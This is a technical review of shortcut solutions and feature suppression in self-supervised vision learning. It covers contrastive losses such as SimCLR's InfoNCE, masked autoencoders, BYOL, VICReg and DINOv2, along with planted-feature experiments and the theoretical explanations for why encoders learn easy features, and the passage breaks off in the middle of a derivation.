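# Shortcut solutions in contrastive learning and masked image modelling

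## Pretext tasks and what counts as a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. In computer vision it usually has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, an encoder (a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers) learns to solve a pretext task. The labels for this task come from the images themselves, such as which two crops belong to the same photograph or what the hidden part of a picture contains. The task is useful only as a way to train the encoder. The second stage applies the encoder to a downstream task, such as classifying objects or finding them in a scene, for which people have supplied labels, often only a few. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a theoretical paper on contrastive losses, describes the usual options for this stage as fine-tuning the encoder or training a lightweight prediction head on top of it.

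Both choices also test the encoder. A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier to its feature vectors, so the score reflects how easily a linear classifier can extract the relevant information from them. Fine-tuning continues training the whole encoder on labelled images, so it may learn features that pretraining missed.

A network can often solve a pretext task without learning the generally useful features that the task is meant to require. Colour statistics, watermarks and even flaws in camera lenses can reveal the answer, and a network that has found such a cue may learn little else. Researchers call these easy solutions shortcuts, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

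### Two families of pretext task

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to tell images apart. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave the method a compact form, SimCLR. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered views of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The two views of one image are a positive pair. For any one view, the anchor, the $2(N-1)$ views of other images in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that vector to a shorter one, $z$. For anchor $i$ and its positive $j$ the loss is

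$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The sum runs over all $2N$ views except the anchor, so it includes the positive. The fraction is therefore the probability that the model assigns to the positive when picking the other view of the anchor's image from these candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is averaged over all positive pairs, and after training the projection head is discarded and the encoder is kept. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) named this the InfoNCE loss and framed it as the cross-entropy of picking one positive out of a set of samples.

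The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. It sets how heavily the loss weights hard negatives, which the encoder currently places close to the anchor, relative to easy ones, which it already places far away. Suppose one negative has similarity 0.6 to the anchor and another has similarity 0. The first pushes on the anchor about 3.3 times as strongly as the second at $\tau = 0.5$, and about 400 times as strongly at $\tau = 0.1$.

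Masked image modelling needs no negatives. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, set out the basic recipe, the masked autoencoder or MAE. It divides an image into a regular grid of patches, 196 of them at the usual size, and hides a random 75%. The encoder receives only the 49 visible patches, each with a code for its position. A smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoded patches together with placeholders for the hidden ones and predicts pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches,

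$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert^2$$

where $x_p$ holds the true pixel values of patch $p$, averaged over its pixels when the error is computed, and $\hat{x}_p$ the predicted ones. Visible patches do not count. The decoder, like SimCLR's projection head, has no use after pretraining.

MAE also shows how much the results of fine-tuning and linear probing can differ. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of the decoder and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 84.8% with a one-block decoder and 84.9% with an eight-block decoder. With a linear probe, it was 65.5% and 73.5%. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder takes over that work, and fine-tuning can retrain the layers in any case.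 A study that reports only fine-tuned accuracy could therefore miss a real weakness in the features. A linear probe can also miss useful features. Retraining a single block of the encoder raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, which suggests that MAE had learned a good deal that a linear classifier could not use.

### Colour fringes and jigsaw tiles

Shortcuts were a problem in self-supervised vision before either method existed. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) took pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. They reasoned that a network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do this well. They also foresaw an obvious shortcut, which was to match lines and textures that continue from one patch into the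 next. To prevent this, they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

That was not enough. Some of a patch's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space came from the same position in the frame, whatever they depicted. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so in some cameras one colour channel, commonly green, shrinks slightly towards the centre of the image. The resulting colour fringes reveal where in the frame a patch came from, and the network can then work out the relative position of two patches from their absolute positions. To confirm this, Doersch and his co-authors trained a network to predict the absolute coordinates of single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best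 images exaggerates that gap, so the more informative result is that the error rose to 0.321 when they removed the green–magenta component of the colours. Their other remedy was to drop two of the three colour channels at random. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed a milder treatment that blurs the colour channels and leaves brightness intact.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, tested how much such cues affect the learned features. They trained a network to identify the permutation of nine shuffled image tiles. To prevent shortcuts, they left a random gap between tiles, normalised the mean and spread of pixel values in each tile, and shifted the colour channels by small random amounts to counter the fringes. They then removed one precaution at a time and measured how well the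 features worked for object detection on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark.

| Precautions | Jigsaw accuracy (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88 | 52.6 |
| No colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| No normalisation | 90 | 43.5 |
| No gap | 98 | 47.7 |

Every omission made the network better at the puzzle and worse at detection, but the gain on the puzzle was a poor predictor of the loss in detection. Closing the gap between tiles raised jigsaw accuracy by ten points and lowered detection by 4.9, while skipping normalisation raised jigsaw accuracy by only two points and lowered detection by 9.1. Failing to guard against colour fringes, the best-known shortcut of the period, lowered detection by 1.5 points.

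A harder pretext task is not always better. When Noroozi and Favaro used 1,000 permutations that closely resembled one another, jigsaw accuracy fell from 71% to 54% and detection performance from 53.2 to 50.2, because many of the puzzles had no clear answer. They concluded that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous".

### Defining a shortcut

For Noroozi and Favaro, a shortcut exploits information that helps with the pretext task but not with a target task such as detection. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) dropped the second condition and defined a shortcut as an easily learned feature that predicts the pretext label and allows the network to stop learning once it has found it. They argued that the downstream tasks are unknown during pretraining and that any feature could be needed for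 some task, as watermarks are for watermark detection. Their remedy uses a second network to alter images and make the pretext task harder. Because the altered images may lack features that a downstream task needs, the method combines features from the altered and unaltered images.

Most of the wider literature on shortcuts concerns supervised learning, where failure is part of the definition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on images where every star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is in one of the other two corners. The network learns to classify the shapes by their location, so it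 scores well on new images with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes move.

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* found that researchers generally used these terms informally. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a formal definition of a shortcut for classification into two classes. It defines a feature as any property of the input that takes exactly two values, and a core feature as one that sorts the inputs exactly as the true labels do. Features $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are compared for a given model using all pairs of inputs that differ in one feature but agree in the other. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both inputs the same output and 0 if not, minus 1 if their true labels agree. $S_\alpha$ is the average score over pairs that differ in $\alpha$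 but agree in $\beta$, and $S_\beta$ is the average over pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. Then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

Li and colleagues use coloured digits as their running example, where the task is to separate digits below five from the rest. A model that relies entirely on colour separates a red 2 from a green 2, although their labels agree, so $S_\alpha = -1$. It groups a red 2 with a red 7, although their labels differ, so $S_\beta = 1$. This gives the maximum bias of 1. Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut, and that wherever a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. The second theorem need not be alarming, because the shortcut can simply be the classifier's own output. This output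 takes two values, so it normally qualifies as a feature, and by the same calculation an imperfect classifier relies on it with a bias of 1.

Three cases show the differences, and a watermark is the easiest. In the rotation task, a network has to predict how many quarter-turns an image has been rotated by, and the lettering of a watermark shows the answer. Minderer and colleagues simulated this by adding a small arrow to the images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A linear probe on the resulting features reached 17.8%, against 81.8% without the arrow. The arrow is a shortcut by their definition because it ends learning early, and by Noroozi and Favaro's because it is useless for recognising what the photographs depict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, single out watermarks as a superficial pattern that also draws contrastive methods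 away from high-level features.

The formal definition can give an odd result for pretext tasks. Suppose the rotation task has only two answers, upright and upside down, and every image carries a watermark. The direction of the lettering then always matches the label, so it is a core feature and, by Li and colleagues' theorem, cannot be a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues the opposite, that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. The formal definition gives the expected result only when the labels of a downstream task, such as cat or dog, replace those of the pretext task. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a related limitation. Its spurious feature carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. This assumes a single target throughout,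 but in self-supervised learning the target changes between the two stages.

Minderer and colleagues give a dog's eyes as an example of an easy solution to a pretext task that is also useful downstream. The eyes are still a shortcut under their definition, because a network that has learned to detect them may never learn about legs or fur. They would not be a shortcut under any definition that requires downstream failure, at least for a classifier of animals.

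Whether average colour counts as a shortcut depends on the training recipe. Chen and colleagues observed that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks exploit this when cropping is the only alteration. Random colour distortion makes colour unreliable for matching crops, so colour stops being a shortcut in the pretext-relative sense, even though the photographs and downstream tasks are the same. In their experiments, raising the distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength increased linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on human labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so more varied training images cannot be the whole explanation for the gain. Under a definition tied to downstream failure, whether colour is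 a shortcut depends on the task, since colour is useful for judging whether a tomato is ripe but much less so for detecting a car.

The pretext-relative definition suits the study of pretraining better, because an experimenter can apply it before anyone has chosen a downstream task. Under this definition, a shortcut is an easily learned feature that solves the pretext task well enough that the encoder stops learning other features. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires evidence that it caused this learning to stop. A simple feature that the encoder learns alongside richer ones does not qualify. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, call the loss of other features "feature suppression". The definition does not cover how much harm a shortcut does, which depends on the downstream task.

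### Shortcuts and collapse

The same literature uses "collapse" for several failures that are easy to confuse with shortcuts. In full collapse, the encoder gives every image the same vector. A loss that only pulled positive pairs together would reward this. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) points out that a squared-error loss would permit such a solution and a contrastive loss avoids it. With InfoNCE, if all similarities are equal, each of the $2N-1$ candidates gets the same probability and the loss is $\log(2N-1)$, which is no better than random guessing. For SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, that is about 9.0. A network with a good shortcut has a low loss, so the training curve is enough to tell the two apart. Doersch and colleagues had a similar failure in early runs, when their network's activations fell to zero and it predicted all eight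 positions with equal probability. They fixed it with batch normalisation, which forces activations to vary across examples.

Dimensional collapse is less visible, because the vectors still differ from image to image but occupy only part of the space available to them. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional output vectors, which measure the spread along each direction. Some had dropped to zero, even though SimCLR trains with negatives. The collapse does not always reach the encoder, which is the part of the network that people keep. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) locates it after the projection head, not before, but Jing and colleagues found it in the encoder's own vectors when they trained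 without a projection head. Dimensional collapse is also distinct from a shortcut, which concerns what the vectors encode. Counting the directions they use cannot establish whether an encoder has learned shape or only colour.

Class collapse occurs in supervised contrastive learning, where all images with the same human label count as positives for one another. An encoder trained on the labels "dog" and "cat" may then fail to separate fluffy dogs from smooth-haired ones. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) call the collapse exact when no linear classifier on the encoder's vectors can predict the subclass better than chance. They distinguish class collapse from feature suppression in unsupervised contrastive learning, where the encoder learns an easy feature irrelevant to the class, such as the grass behind the dog, instead of harder features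 that identify the animal.

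## How easy negatives let a simple feature satisfy a contrastive loss

In ordinary contrastive training, the negatives come from images drawn at random from the same dataset as the anchor. Two random photographs usually differ in many obvious ways, so a crude feature separates most pairs. Once the encoder has learned that feature, nearly all negatives are easy and the loss is low, so learning anything else would reduce the loss only slightly.

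### Counting bits

Suppose each anchor has one positive and 1,023 negatives, and every image carries a random 10-bit code that is the same in both of its views. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible codes, so on average about one negative shares the anchor's code. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.93$. An encoder that has learned only the code, and nothing about the objects in the images, can rule out every negative with a different code. This typically leaves the positive and one negative, for a loss of about $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

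The figure of 0.69 is slightly too high, because the number of matching negatives, $M$, varies from anchor to anchor. The ideal loss for one anchor is $\ln(1 + M)$, and its average over anchors is 0.57. For about 37% of anchors no negative has the same code, and the loss is zero. The same calculation for codes of other lengths gives:

| Bits in the code | Negatives sharing the anchor's code (average) | Average loss | Probability of the positive (average) |
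|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 63% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 98% |

The training signal shrinks along with the loss. InfoNCE pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to it, so a negative that the code already distinguishes from the anchor has almost no effect. The remaining push comes from negatives that share the anchor's code, and at 15 bits only about 3% of anchors have such a negative.

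These numbers assume that the encoder reads the code perfectly and can drive the probability of every other negative to zero. The temperature prevents the latter, since cosine similarity has a limited range and a large set of vectors cannot all point away from one another. *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives the exact minimum of InfoNCE. For an anchor with one positive and $N-1$ negatives, it is

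$$\ln\left(1 + (N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{N}{(N-1)\,\tau}\right)\right)$$

With $N = 1{,}024$ and $\tau = 0.2$ this comes to 2.06, so no encoder can reach 0.57 at that temperature. This limit doesn't encourage the encoder to learn the harder features, though. If the encoder gives each of the 1,024 codes its own vector and spaces these vectors as evenly as possible, it reaches a loss of about 2.17 from the code alone. Telling every image apart would lower the loss by only 0.11 more. At $\tau = 0.1$ the code alone gives a loss of 0.60 and the limit is 0.04, so learning the harder features can reduce the loss by more.

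A larger batch supplies more negatives that share the code, but the batch has to double with each extra bit to keep the expected number of matches the same. With $n$ negatives and $b$ bits, that number is $n/2^b$. SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images supplies 8,190 negatives, enough for about one match at 13 bits. Using all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs as negatives at once would extend this only to about 20 bits, and 30 bits would take $2^{30}$ negatives, or 1.07 billion.

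Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found the same growth experimentally. They divided the contrastive loss into an alignment term, which rewards similar vectors for the two views of an image, and a distribution term, which rewards spreading the vectors of all images apart. They then trained a network on the distribution term alone, using 32 × 32 images with $k$ binary channels. Each channel was constant across the image, so the dataset contained exactly $k$ bits of information. The term stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required multiplying the batch size. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than 1 billion, in line with the count above. The experiment did not test the full loss, however, because the images had no second view to align with.

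Information theory leads to the same ceiling. Subtracting the InfoNCE loss from the logarithm of the number of candidates gives a lower bound on the mutual information between two views, which is the amount of information they share. Because the loss cannot be negative, this bound cannot exceed 10 bits with 1,024 candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that two views of a natural image probably share more information than such a bound can measure. In the idealised example, the encoder that has learned only the code reaches 9.2 of the 10 bits, so its loss is only slightly higher than that of an encoder that has captured everything the views share.

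The count does not rule out further learning once a network has learned the code, because some anchors still have a negative with the same code, and only other features can separate those pairs. Experiments would have to measure how well an actual network learns those features.

### Colour as a natural code

The colours of an ordinary photograph provide something close to such a code. If a network could distinguish ten levels of average brightness in each of the three colour channels, it would have 1,000 combinations, or almost 10 bits. Photographs do not use all combinations equally, which lowers the figure, but a full colour histogram contains much more information than three averages. That may be enough for the shortcut Chen and colleagues suspected networks use when cropping is the only transformation.

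Their evidence comes from a test of seven image transformations, singly and in pairs. They took one crop of each ImageNet photograph, left one copy of it unchanged and applied the transformations to the other copy. After pretraining they measured accuracy with a linear probe. With any single transformation, the network could match the two copies almost perfectly, yet the best of the resulting encoders reached only 33.1%. That was the one trained with a further random crop. Adding a second transformation after this crop gave the following results:

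| Transformation after the crop | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Rotation | 30.2 |
| Cutout (blanking a square) | 33.9 |
| Blur | 35.0 |
| Noise | 39.9 |
| Sobel filter (edges only) | 46.0 |
| Colour distortion | 56.3 |

The ranking fits the colour explanation well. Colour distortion helped most, followed by the Sobel filter, which replaces the image with its edges and so removes most of the colour information. Rotation and blur, which leave the overall colours nearly intact, made little difference or did harm. Colour distortion without the extra crop reached only 18.8%, presumably because every edge and shape was then in the same place in both copies. Cropping makes it harder to match the copies by position but still allows matching by colour, while colour distortion does the reverse. All these scores are lower than SimCLR's normal ones because transforming only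 one of the two copies weakens the training.

The ablation does not show what the encoders had learned. A direct test would measure how well their vectors predict colour histograms and shape, with and without the distortion. In photographs, it is also hard to vary the information in one feature while keeping everything else fixed, so researchers have turned to features they add themselves.

### Planted features

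Chen, Luo and Li built three kinds of dataset in which two features compete. In one, they laid handwritten digits from MNIST over ImageNet photographs. Each photograph received one digit image, copied to nine fixed positions, before SimCLR's usual cropping and colour distortion. They varied the number of different digit images in the training set to control how useful the digits were for telling photographs apart. With many digit images, the digit alone identified most photographs, but with few, many photographs shared the same digit image and the encoder needed other features to separate them.

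As that number rose, linear probes on SimCLR's features became better at classifying the digits and much worse at classifying the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. When Chen, Luo and Li trained the same type of network on ImageNet's human labels, the digits hardly affected its accuracy, so the digits had not made the objects unrecognisable. Colour distortion did not prevent the shortcut, because a digit remains legible after its colours change.

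Robinson and colleagues also placed digits on photographs from the STL10 dataset and compared seven SimCLR encoders trained with different settings. The encoders with lower InfoNCE loss tended to be better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. The pattern was similar in 33 encoders trained on synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, where those with lower loss tended to predict colour more accurately and shape and texture less accurately. These are correlations, and the training settings may have influenced both the loss and the features, but they are still a reason not to choose between encoders by their contrastive loss.

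The random-bit datasets come closest to the counting example. Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image and wrote it in binary as extra channels next to the red, green and blue ones. Every pixel of an extra channel had the same value, and the transformations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image always contained the same integer. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding a few bits sharply reduced linear-probe accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits brought the features down to the level of a network that ignores the colour channels, which is about where the ideal loss in the table above reaches zero.

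Chen, Luo and Li tried several contrastive losses, a range of batch sizes, and momentum contrast, which keeps a store of negatives from earlier batches, but none of them prevented this. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse features when there were no extra bits. Xue and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST and found that a larger embedding, one with more dimensions in the output vectors, reduced the damage. The bit count cannot explain that result. It describes how far a feature can lower the loss, and it depends only on the code and the number of negatives, not on how much the network can represent.

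The remaining dataset needs no artificial channels. Chen, Luo and Li placed two MNIST digits on a canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One always measured 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. They pretrained a network with random cropping and resizing, then fitted linear classifiers to images with a single digit of each size. The results below are for the small digit, with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2:

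| Side of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR (%) | Supervised (%) | Untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

Enlarging the neighbouring digit reduced SimCLR's accuracy on the unchanged small digit from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Its accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99% throughout. A temperature of 0.05 delayed the decline, but accuracy on the small digit still ended at 39.9%. The supervised network used the same crops and stayed at 99.0% on the small digit, so cropping had not made that digit unlearnable.

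Both digits come from the same collection and are equally informative about which image a view belongs to, so the amount of information cannot explain which digit the encoder learns. Size probably matters because a large digit affects more pixels and is more likely to appear in both random crops. The sudden drop between 40 and 60 pixels also suggests that suppression can set in over a narrow range of conditions, so a study that tests only one setting could miss it.

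The starting point of 98.7% is limited evidence that a contrastive loss can preserve two features. When both digits measure 20 × 20 pixels, a single digit detector works for both, so the features do not really compete. The same applies to another result from Chen, Luo and Li, in which SimCLR kept an accuracy of at least 96.4% with up to 16 equally large digits on the canvas. The 40-pixel case is better evidence, because the digits differ in size by a factor of two and SimCLR still recognises both with more than 98% accuracy.

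Chen, Luo and Li concede that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. A real photograph rarely contains a feature that is constant across all pixels, survives every transformation and is unrelated to everything else in the image. The experiments show that suppression can be almost total, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary photographs.

### How much loss counts as suppression

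The experiments measure suppression by a drop in probe accuracy, while the formal definitions set fixed thresholds. Robinson and colleagues say an encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature's value leaves the distribution of the encoder's output vectors exactly the same. Even at 20.3% probe accuracy, the small digit is not suppressed under this definition, because guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the vectors still contain some information about the digit.

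*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to the diagnosis of a type of leukaemia, sets a much lower threshold for suppression. It uses a list of target functions, chosen without reference to the encoder, each of which carries some information about which image a view came from. The encoder exhibits suppression relative to this list if the list contains at least one target that no linear function of the encoder's output reproduces exactly. Almost any real encoder, even one with a probe accuracy of 98.7%, would fail that test for some target.

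The useful cases are between these extremes, where a comparison with a control is more informative than either threshold. The two-digit experiment has three controls: the same digit next to a smaller neighbour, a supervised network and an untrained network.

### Methods without negatives

Chen, Luo and Li tested two methods that use no negatives on the random-bit data and got opposite results. If easy negatives were the whole cause, both methods should have been immune to the shortcut.

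One was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. With a model of the same size, the extra bits on MNIST had little effect on how well its features classified digits. A likely reason is that reconstruction error adds up over all the pixels and channels. Reproducing the random bits perfectly reduces the error only in their own channels, so encoding the digit still lowers the loss. With InfoNCE, by contrast, one feature that identifies the image can eliminate almost all of the loss.

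The other was BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020) as an alternative to contrastive learning. BYOL trains one network to predict the vector that a second network produces for another view of the same image. The second network is a slowly moving average of the first, and BYOL doesn't use other images as negatives. Chen, Luo and Li found in preliminary experiments, for which they published no figures, that BYOL also showed feature suppression on the random-bit data.

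BYOL does cope better with colour. Grill and colleagues removed image transformations from both methods and measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Transformations | SimCLR (%) | BYOL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| No colour distortion | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Random crops only | 40.3 | 59.4 |

"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" argues that BYOL's encoder must predict whatever the averaged network has captured, so training encourages it to keep other features even when colour is enough to match the views. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it, because the two methods differ in more than their use of negatives, and BYOL still loses 9.1 points without colour distortion. The random bits may also be a harder test than colour, since they match exactly between views, while the colours of two crops match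 only roughly.

Later work weakens the case that view-matching methods need colour distortion. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, which trains a student network to match a teacher, a slow running average of the student, and to predict the teacher's features for masked patches. After pretraining on 142 million images, DINOv2 reached 84.4% on ImageNet with all its transformations and 83.4% with only crops and masking. Without masked prediction, the gap widened to 84.0% against 82.1%, but it was still far smaller than SimCLR's or BYOL's.

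In one comparison, Moutakanni and colleagues applied the same random colour distortion to every view of an image and a different one to each image. Colour could still serve as a shortcut, because the views of an image still matched in colour and the distortion itself was another clue to which image they came from. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by only about 1.3 points. They conclude that colour distortion helps mainly by making a small dataset more varied. They also show that training settings can exaggerate the damage from removing colour distortion. When DINOv2 was pretrained on ImageNet with random crops and resizing, changing the settings alone raised accuracy from 49.6% to 78.7%. Training settings may also explain part of SimCLR's 27.6-point loss, but they tested no InfoNCE model, so their results don't establish whether scale and tuning would prevent that loss.

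Experiments on video show more clearly that a shortcut can arise without negatives. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports tests on short videos of a single dot moving over a noisy background. The encoder had to produce vectors from which a second network could predict the vectors of later frames. One version used SimCLR's loss, and another used VICReg, which has no negatives and instead penalises vectors that vary too little across the batch or whose components are correlated. When the noise changed with every frame, linear probes could recover the dot's position from both versions. When each video kept one fixed noise pattern, the probes failed on both, while a model trained to reconstruct pixels performed well with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

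The paper also constructs the shortcut for VICReg, in which the encoder copies some of the background noise into its output and ignores the dot. The noise is the same in every frame of a video, so the next vector can be predicted with zero error. The noise differs between videos, so with enough noise the vectors vary as much as the variance penalty requires. The noise values are also independent of one another, which brings the correlation penalty to zero. The whole loss is then zero, even though the vectors contain no information about the dot.

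Negatives are therefore not the only cause of shortcuts. SimCLR and VICReg both reward vectors that agree between views of the same source and differ between sources, so any feature with those two properties can satisfy either loss. SimCLR uses negatives to enforce the differences between sources, while VICReg uses variance and correlation penalties. BYOL has no explicit term that enforces these differences, but the random bits still suppressed its learning of other features. Easy negatives explain why a few bits are enough to saturate InfoNCE, and the bit count applies only to that loss.

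The choice of negatives can still remove a shortcut, as Gulati and Nemenman (2026) showed in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* using the moving dot and real video of a swinging pendulum. Negatives usually come from other videos, so the encoder can distinguish them from the anchor by the fixed noise alone. Gulati and Nemenman instead took negatives from other moments of the same video. All candidates then share the noise, so the encoder has to identify the positive by something that changes over time. Under strong fixed noise, this change alone reduced the error in recovering the dot's position or the pendulum's angle from near the level of random guessing to near that of a supervised network.

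The method needs videos long enough for the system to pass through a representative range of its states, and it still performed poorly when the noise changed on about the same timescale as the length of the video. It also doesn't train the encoder to represent anything that stays constant within a video, such as dust on the lens or the identity of the object. A collection of single photographs doesn't come with such negatives, so an experimenter who wants negatives that share the anchor's colours or background has to find or construct them.

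## Whether the loss, the optimiser or the augmentations are to blame

A simple feature can bring the contrastive loss close to its minimum, but this doesn't explain why training fails to go further or show whether an encoder at the minimum would have learned the other features. One explanation is that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, gets stuck before reaching the minimum. Another is that the loss has many minima, some of which leave features out, so even perfect optimisation wouldn't guarantee that the encoder learns every feature. A third is that gradient descent tends towards the simplest of these minima, and the augmentations, the random transformations that produce the two views, affect which one is simplest.

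### Stuck short of the minimum

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that optimisation fails. They start with an encoder that has few output dimensions and must discard some information about the image even at its lowest possible loss. Padding its vectors with zeros to match the length of a larger encoder's changes none of the similarities between them, so the loss stays the same and the information is still missing. The gradient at this padded solution is also zero, so a larger encoder that reaches it stops improving, even though its extra dimensions are unused. Moving away from this solution would also reduce the loss very little, because the lowest achievable loss hardly falls once the output has more than about 200 dimensions.

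The proof shows only that the padded solution is "a saddle point or a local minimum". Training can escape a saddle point because some small change lowers the loss, whereas no small change does so at a local minimum.

The simplest case is a saddle point. With four images and one output dimension, the only vectors of unit length are +1 and −1, and the best encoder puts two images at each. Padding these vectors with a zero places the two pairs at opposite points of a circle. If the images in each pair then move apart along the circle, the loss falls steadily until the four vectors form a square. At a temperature of 0.5, the part of the loss that rewards spreading falls from 1.33 to 0.87. In higher dimensions, when many images cover the smaller sphere evenly, pushing a random half of them slightly one way along an empty dimension and the rest the other way also lowers the loss.

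Saddles of this kind need not trap an optimiser. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves for a supervised classification loss that every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction in which the loss decreases, and that gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes the saddles. However, both this analysis and the padding argument assume that the feature vectors can move freely. In a real encoder the weights restrict how the vectors can move, so neither result establishes what happens there.

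The experiments support the argument better than the proof does. Li, Fan and colleagues used images of a digit on a randomly chosen photograph. A classifier on SimCLR's frozen features recognised the digit 16.0% of the time with 512 feature dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024, so the extra dimensions did not help. The researchers also tried adding a loss for reconstructing missing parts of the image. Accuracy was 24.9% when they trained on both losses from the start, and 88.3% when they trained on reconstruction alone for the first 30 of 200 epochs. Both runs minimised the same combined loss from epoch 31, so the difference came from the state each had reached by then. This would be expected if contrastive training can settle early into a state it cannot leave. It doesn't show that InfoNCE alone would have preserved the digit, because the reconstruction loss stayed on throughout.

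### Encoders that tie at the minimum

Robinson and colleagues show that minimising the loss may not stop an encoder from suppressing a feature. They model an image as a combination of independent features. In their strict sense, an encoder suppresses a feature if its output vectors contain no information about it, and distinguishes a feature if images with different values of it never share an output vector. Many encoders do neither. The paper's Proposition 1 states that, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss.

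The proof uses the limit of infinitely many negatives, where InfoNCE becomes, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

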